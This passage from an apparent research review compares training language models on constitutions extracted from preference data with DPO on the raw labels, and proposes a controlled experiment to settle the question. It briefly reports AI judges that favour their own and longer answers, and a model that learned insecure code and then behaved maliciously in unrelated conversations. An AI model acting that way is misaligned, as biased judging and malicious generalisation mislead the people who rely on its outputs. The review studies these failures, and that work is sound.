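| Kyrychenko and colleagues | 58 or 15, drawn at random | fixed pairs from a dataset | Llama-3-8B | none |
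| Bell and colleagues, ICAI model | 10, drawn at random | the policy's own, sampled once | GPT-4.1-mini | none |

AutoRule's verifier was a model of the same size and family as C3AI's judge, so a weak judge alone cannot explain C3AI's poor adherence. However, the verifier only had to decide whether one answer satisfied one rule, while C3AI's judge had to choose between two answers under a principle that might be irrelevant to both. AutoRule used a strong model to extract the rules. Wang and Xiong did not repeat the training with a weaker extractor or a stronger verifier, so it is not known which part most needs a capable model.

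A principle's relevance to the prompt may matter more. C3AI and the ICAI experiment used a randomly drawn principle to decide each comparison, even if it did not fit the prompt. Prompt-specific rubrics avoid this problem, as does AutoRule, which counts an irrelevant rule as satisfied for both answers. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but none of these teams trained the same policy once with random principles and once with relevant ones. The closest test is the clustering by Ramji and colleagues, which shows that principles can come from a shared list with little loss, as long as each prompt gets a suitable one.

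*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) provides direct evidence for drawing new criteria from fresh answers. It extracts criteria during reinforcement learning by comparing pairs of responses, which improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. New criteria can catch errors that appear only once the policy has changed, too late to be included in a list extracted before training. But AutoRule succeeded with fixed rules applied to fresh answers, and OpenRubrics succeeded with fixed pairs, so fresh answers are not necessary for a gain. They are also not enough to make up for missing principles, since the ICAI model learned from its own answers and still gave harmful advice.

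Whether scores are graded or binary seems to matter less than it first appears. Wang and Xiong argue for yes-or-no verdicts but did not train with graded ones for comparison. They sum the verdicts over 25 rules, but with two answers per prompt, GRPO uses only which answer scored higher. DPO labels and the fixed rewards in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also record only which answer won. C3AI and the ICAI model used the same kind of signal, so the signal cannot explain why they did worse. Graded scores would matter more with larger groups of answers, where reward variance can affect how quickly the policy learns.

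Keeping a learned reward model may also help, because it breaks ties and can supply preferences that the rules omit. OpenRubrics shows that a policy can improve without one, but its judge was trained on many preference labels, so the preference data still influenced the policy through the judge as well as through the written criteria.

Much of the contrast may also come from differences in what the researchers measured. AutoRule and OpenRubrics report gains in helpfulness and instruction following, but neither paper tests whether the trained policy resists harmful requests. UltraFeedback, the source of AutoRule's 25 rules, consists mostly of ordinary requests, as does HelpSteer2. These tests would have missed a weakness like the ICAI model's, which appeared only on hostile prompts.

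## Head-to-head: training on the constitution or on the raw preference data

No published study seems to have trained the same base model twice on the same preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with labels from a constitution extracted from those pairs. AutoRule has no DPO baseline, and the DPO baselines for OpenRubrics mostly use labels from reward models or an AI judge. The closest evidence comes from two experiments that keep the original labels and add written principles to the training prompts. Older comparisons of AI labels with human labels are also relevant, although they did not use principles derived from preference data.

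### One extracted principle in the prompt

In 2025, a student in a Stanford course on reinforcement learning compared ordinary DPO with DPO guided by an ICAI constitution. The student first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on about 78,000 chat exchanges, then trained two copies of that model with DPO on UltraFeedback, using the same labels. For one copy, the student added an extracted principle to the end of every prompt.

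The extraction was crude. GPT-4o-mini proposed three principles for each of 2,000 pairs, and the algorithm grouped all 6,000 into only three clusters and picked one principle at random from each. Two of the three, about mentioning a job posting and focusing on a government action, would apply to very few other pairs, and neither ended up in the constitution. That left one principle, which the student reworded as an instruction to stay focused on relevant subjects.

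A large reward model from Nvidia then scored the models' answers to 400 prompts:

| Model | Mean reward | Win rate against the fine-tuned model | "#" characters in 400 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned only | −24.25 | | 1,217 |
| DPO | −23.53 | 56.5% | 2,116 |
| DPO with the principle in the prompt | −25.73 | 37.3% | 4,956 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either result. The student ran out of time and trained the version with the principle for far fewer steps. But a shorter run should leave a model close to its starting point, and this model ended up well below it.

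Many of the extra "#" characters were hashtags, though the character also marks comments in code. After answering a question about museums, for example, the model added a string of hashtags and thanked somebody for a nonexistent review. The student suspects that the model interpreted "relevant subjects" as trending topics, but ordinary DPO also increased the number of "#" characters.

During training, the version with the principle had looked better than ordinary DPO, with a lower loss and higher accuracy on held-out pairs. Both measures only compare the two answers in each pair. Suppose training cuts the probability of the preferred answer to a half of its starting value and that of the rejected answer to a quarter. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.659, although the model has become less likely to give either answer. The lost probability goes to other text, which could include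 hashtags. The student didn't report the probabilities needed to check whether this happened, but the result shows why a comparison has to include answers that the models write themselves.

This is weak evidence against extracted constitutions. It comes from an unreviewed course report, whose summary still claims that the method improved the model. The constitution had a single vague principle, and the model was tiny. The original labels stayed in place, so the experiment tested whether adding a principle to the data helps, not whether a principle can replace the data.

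### A fuller rubric that disappears during training

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of the same kind in *RubricOpt*. Their rubric covers eight qualities, including sound reasoning, completeness and factual grounding, and lists something to prefer and something to avoid for each. Its clauses come from a fixed bank, not from preference pairs. The rubric is in every prompt at the start of training, then appears less and less often, and is absent for the last tenth of the run. The main tests also omit it, so they measure what the model has learned.

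Both versions use the same pairs, labels and loss. Including the rubric in the prompt can still affect training because each answer's probability depends on the whole prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the updates with and without the rubric on about 7,000 pairs and found that their directions differed by roughly 40 degrees.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for ordinary DPO and the second is for DPO with the rubric. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the average covers seven benchmarks, including BBH. The BBH and average results come from models trained on the Tulu3 preference dataset, and the Arena-Hard results come from models trained on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset.

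| Model | BBH | Average of seven benchmarks | Arena-Hard win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 → 19.6 | 48.2 → 50.0 | 50.9% → 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 → 48.3 | incomplete for DPO | 64.2% → 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4 → 32.5 | 45.3 → 45.3 | 24.0% → 25.8% |

The rubric helped both Qwen models on BBH and hurt Mistral by nearly as much as it helped the larger Qwen. Qwen3-4B's BBH scores are so low that guessing might do better, since many of the tasks are multiple choice. Some of its gain could therefore come from answering in a format the scoring program recognises. Each of the three Arena-Hard gains is small enough to be chance, though all go in the same direction.

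DPO on Tulu3 also lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on these benchmarks from the original model's 51.6. The rubric recovered about half of that loss, so the original model still scored best.

The benefit also varied by dataset. On HelpSteer3, the rubric raised Qwen3-4B's average by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.8 on Tulu3. A judge found a difference in reasoning quality in about 15% of HelpSteer3 pairs and 41% of Tulu3 pairs. A clause about reasoning adds little to the label when both answers are equally well reasoned, which may explain part of the gap.

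In a short pilot, Chen and colleagues also compared two criteria of nearly equal length, one about reasoning and one about clarity. On a reasoning test that allowed four attempts at each problem, the model scored 70.8% with the reasoning criterion and 68.6% with the clarity criterion. The wording seems to matter, but the better criterion only matched ordinary DPO, which also scored 70.8%. The main comparison did not include a run with irrelevant text in the prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the rubric's content.

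The student's model differs from these models in too many ways to identify why its result was so much worse. One plausible reason is that the student never phased the principle out. A model that always sees a principle during training may learn to give good answers only when the principle is present, and the student doesn't specify whether the test prompts included it.

### AI labels against human labels

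Researchers have been comparing human labels with language-model labels for longer, usually to save money. In a study first published in 2023, Lee and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with a version that took its preferences from an off-the-shelf language model instead. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports that the two methods performed similarly on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same account and notes that AI labels are much cheaper to collect in large numbers.

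These experiments show that human labels aren't always necessary, but they aren't evidence that constitutions derived from preference data work. The judge's preferences came from its earlier training and its prompt, not from principles extracted from the pairs. If a judge can match human labels without a constitution, the constitution may have contributed nothing when a judge that uses one also matches them.

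*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) provides a way to state what a constitution would have to contribute. Let g be the probability that people prefer the first of two answers and g̃ the probability that the AI judge prefers it. The judge is biased wherever the two differ. Write g̃_c for the judge's probability when it follows constitution c. If the aim is to reproduce human preferences, the constitution helps when

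$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\tilde g_c - g\big| \;<\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\tilde g - g\big|$$

that is, when it brings the judge closer to people on average. As the AlpacaEval results suggest, there is little room for this on ordinary preferences, which the judge already shares.

The inequality also shows why the average alone isn't enough. A constitution could reduce the judge's random errors without reducing its consistent ones. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* lists three consistent errors that researchers have found in language model judges, which tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and their own answers. An extracted constitution that favours detailed answers could strengthen the bias toward longer ones.

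### Failures that come from self-generated text

A model trained with a constitution can also fail for reasons unrelated to the constitution's principles. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated Anthropic's Constitutional AI procedure with Llama-3-8B and Anthropic's published, hand-written principles. The model was first trained on about 10,000 of its own revised answers to hostile questions. GPT-4o then used a principle to choose between pairs of the model's new answers, and the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

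The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HEx-PHI test set fell from 71% to 42%, but the average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score dropped by one point, compared with 0.2 in the first. The finished model's answers sometimes ended in a loop, repeating a wish for the user to have a great day.

Zhang attributes the repetition to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. Fine-tuning on them apparently taught the model to repeat itself, and a first answer that ended in a loop could also spoil the second turn. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by removing the emojis and retraining. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show this.

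If Zhang is right about the emojis, the collapse isn't evidence against the principles, since none of them called for emojis or farewells. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained the same kind of model on existing answers that a judge had relabelled, and found no loss of general knowledge or mathematical ability, though their tests would probably not have detected repeated farewells. A fair comparison with raw preference data therefore has to use the same answers in both runs. Otherwise, a model trained on its own revisions could do better or worse than one trained with DPO because of the quality of its training text.

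Zhang's study has no run with human labels, so we also can't tell whether the MT-Bench score fell more than it would have with ordinary safety training. DPO on human harmlessness labels might have made the model less helpful too.

### What each route keeps and loses

DPO can learn any regularity in the labels, including ones nobody could describe, while a constitution keeps only what fits into a few sentences. The 15 dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues named for language model answers covered only about a seventh as much variation as the 15 best directions of any kind would have. So more of the loss comes from having to put each item into words than from the length of the list. Much of the unnamed variation may be unrelated to preference, but a model trained on the labels can use any part that is related.

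The raw labels also contain mistakes, which a constitution can leave out. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* notes that inconsistent or wrong annotations harm DPO. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) cites a study in which a reward model gave the higher score to the answer human labellers had rejected in a significant share of pairs. Those pairs may be mislabelled, though the reward model could be wrong instead.

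Developers can deal with noise in preference data without a constitution. They can clean the dataset, use a loss that tolerates wrong labels, or give less weight to pairs whose answers are nearly equal. An ordinary reward model also averages over many annotators' mistakes. To justify using a constitution, it has to be shown to do something these methods can't.

Constitutions are more likely to help with biases that annotators share. Henneking and Beger suggest that filtering principles during extraction could keep a model from learning unwanted habits such as writing longer answers. Their only evidence is their inconclusive prompting test, and several ICAI constitutions contain principles favouring length or detail. But a person can delete such a principle more easily than they can remove the same preference from thousands of pairs in a dataset.

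Editing a constitution is easy, but the edit's effect on the trained model is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues let their model propose changes to its own rubric, and an automatic check accepted one. The edit added seven words, mainly to require that factual claims rest on the given information or on explicitly sourced common knowledge. They continued training twice from the same model, once with the old rubric and once with the new one. The new wording raised MT-Bench by 0.41 points and left BBH and Arena-Hard almost unchanged. Since the extra training with the old rubric had lowered MT-Bench by 0.51, a difference of 0.41 may not mean much. Some of the feedback that led to the edit also came from the questions used in the final test.

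A developer who finds an unwanted pattern can also correct the raw data, as Movva and colleagues did by flipping labels that marked refusals as the worse response. Extracting a constitution can therefore help people find labels that need changing, even if nobody trains on it.

Training on examples can also teach a model far more than anyone intended. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a model that learned to write insecure code and then behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to programming. A written principle could rule out such a generalisation, but only while it is in the model's context. Once a judge has used the constitution to produce labels, DPO treats those labels like any others, and the policy is not trained on the text of the principle. The constitution is more likely to prevent unintended generalisation when its text stays in the training prompts or when the model learns to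 reason about its principles.

A constitution and a reward model trained on the human labels can both label new answers without more annotators. The choice between them depends on which generalises better.

A page of principles is much easier to check than a preference dataset. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes this as a shift from overseeing annotators to auditing the constitutional text. It also treats the text and the AI judge as one specification, so replacing either requires new tests. Clifford and colleagues found that the judge also applies criteria that aren't in the principles, so an auditor who reads only the principles sees only part of what the policy will learn.

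Extracting a constitution takes extra computation and time, whereas DPO can train directly on the preference labels. Henneking and Beger note that ICAI sends every preference pair to a language model twice, and that their own clustering of answer pairs adds considerable delay.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive comparison would start every run from the same base model, after the same initial fine-tuning, and use the same prompts, pairs of answers, loss, settings and number of steps. Only the source of the labels would differ:

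| Source of the labels | What a comparison with the extracted constitution would show |
| --- | --- |
| Human annotators | whether the constitution can replace the original labels |
| Judge with the extracted constitution | (the run under test) |
| Same judge, told only to pick the better answer | whether the principles add anything to the judge's own preferences |
| Same judge with an unrelated constitution | whether the content of the principles matters |
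| Same judge with a short hand-written constitution | whether extraction was worth the effort |
| Reward model trained on the human labels | whether principles do more than average out annotators' mistakes |

The first four are the minimum. The unrelated constitution controls for the effects of the prompt's format. Its rules should have little to do with any of the answers, like those about cats and colours.

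Some of the answer is available before any training. For pair i, let s_i be +1 if the label favours answer A and −1 if it favours B, and let v_i be the change to the model's parameters that raises A's probability relative to B's. At the start of DPO, the average update over N pairs is β/2N times the sum of s_i v_i. The difference between the update from human labels (H) and the one from constitution labels (C) is therefore

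$$\frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i^{H}-s_i^{C}\big)\,v_i \;=\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i:\,s_i^{H}\neq s_i^{C}} s_i^{H}\,v_i$$

The two training runs initially differ only because of the pairs that the constitution and the annotators label differently. If the constitution reproduces 65% of the labels on 10,000 pairs, there are 3,500 such pairs. Researchers could show a few hundred of them to careful reviewers who don't know which label came from where. If the reviewers mostly side with the constitution, it has probably corrected mistakes, and if they mostly side with the annotators, it has probably lost information. In the earlier example, where annotators are right 75% of the time and a judge is right 90% of the time, the judge would be right on three quarters of the disagreements. Comparing the judge's labels with and without the constitution would also show how many the principles changed.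 If they changed very few, the expensive part of the experiment would be pointless.

The dataset should include some preferences that differ from the judge's, such as those of an unusual group of users, so that the constitution can change the judge's decisions. It should also include enough pairs involving safety for extraction to produce a safety principle. The base model should have had little alignment training, since otherwise all the runs may give similar results.

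How the constitution is applied also matters, because a randomly drawn principle is often irrelevant to the pair. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose five rules for each pair from a pool of 100 written by GPT-4, favouring rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differed most. Principles extracted from preference data could be chosen the same way. Repeating the constitution run with a second judge would also be worthwhile, because any result will depend partly on which judge is used.

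Researchers should extract the principles from one part of the data and check their accuracy on another. When Clifford and colleagues chose principles to suit a majority vote, the vote was about 9 points less accurate on new pairs than on the pairs used to select them. When a judge read the same lists of principles, its accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

For the final evaluation, people who don't know which model wrote which answer should compare the models' responses to new prompts. A language model could do some of the comparisons, but it should come from a different family than the judge and should not see the constitution. The tests should correct for response length and include hostile prompts, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and factual questions. A separate test can measure how well each model follows the principles. Loss on held-out labels shouldn't determine which training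 signal is better, because a judge may label more consistently than people do, and consistent labels are easier to fit whether or not they are right.

The comparison would also have to be larger than most so far. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, researchers need about 800 prompts, and for 53% they need about 2,200. They also need several training runs for each kind of label, with different random seeds, to show how much results vary between runs.

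Using the same pairs for every run tests the quality of the labels, but it removes the constitution's main practical advantage, which is that it can label new prompts cheaply. A second experiment could instead give each method the same budget. One run would spend all of it on human labels. The others would spend part of it on human labels, derive either a constitution or a reward model from them, and use that to label many more pairs. A constitution could perform better in this experiment even if it performed worse when every run used the same pairs.
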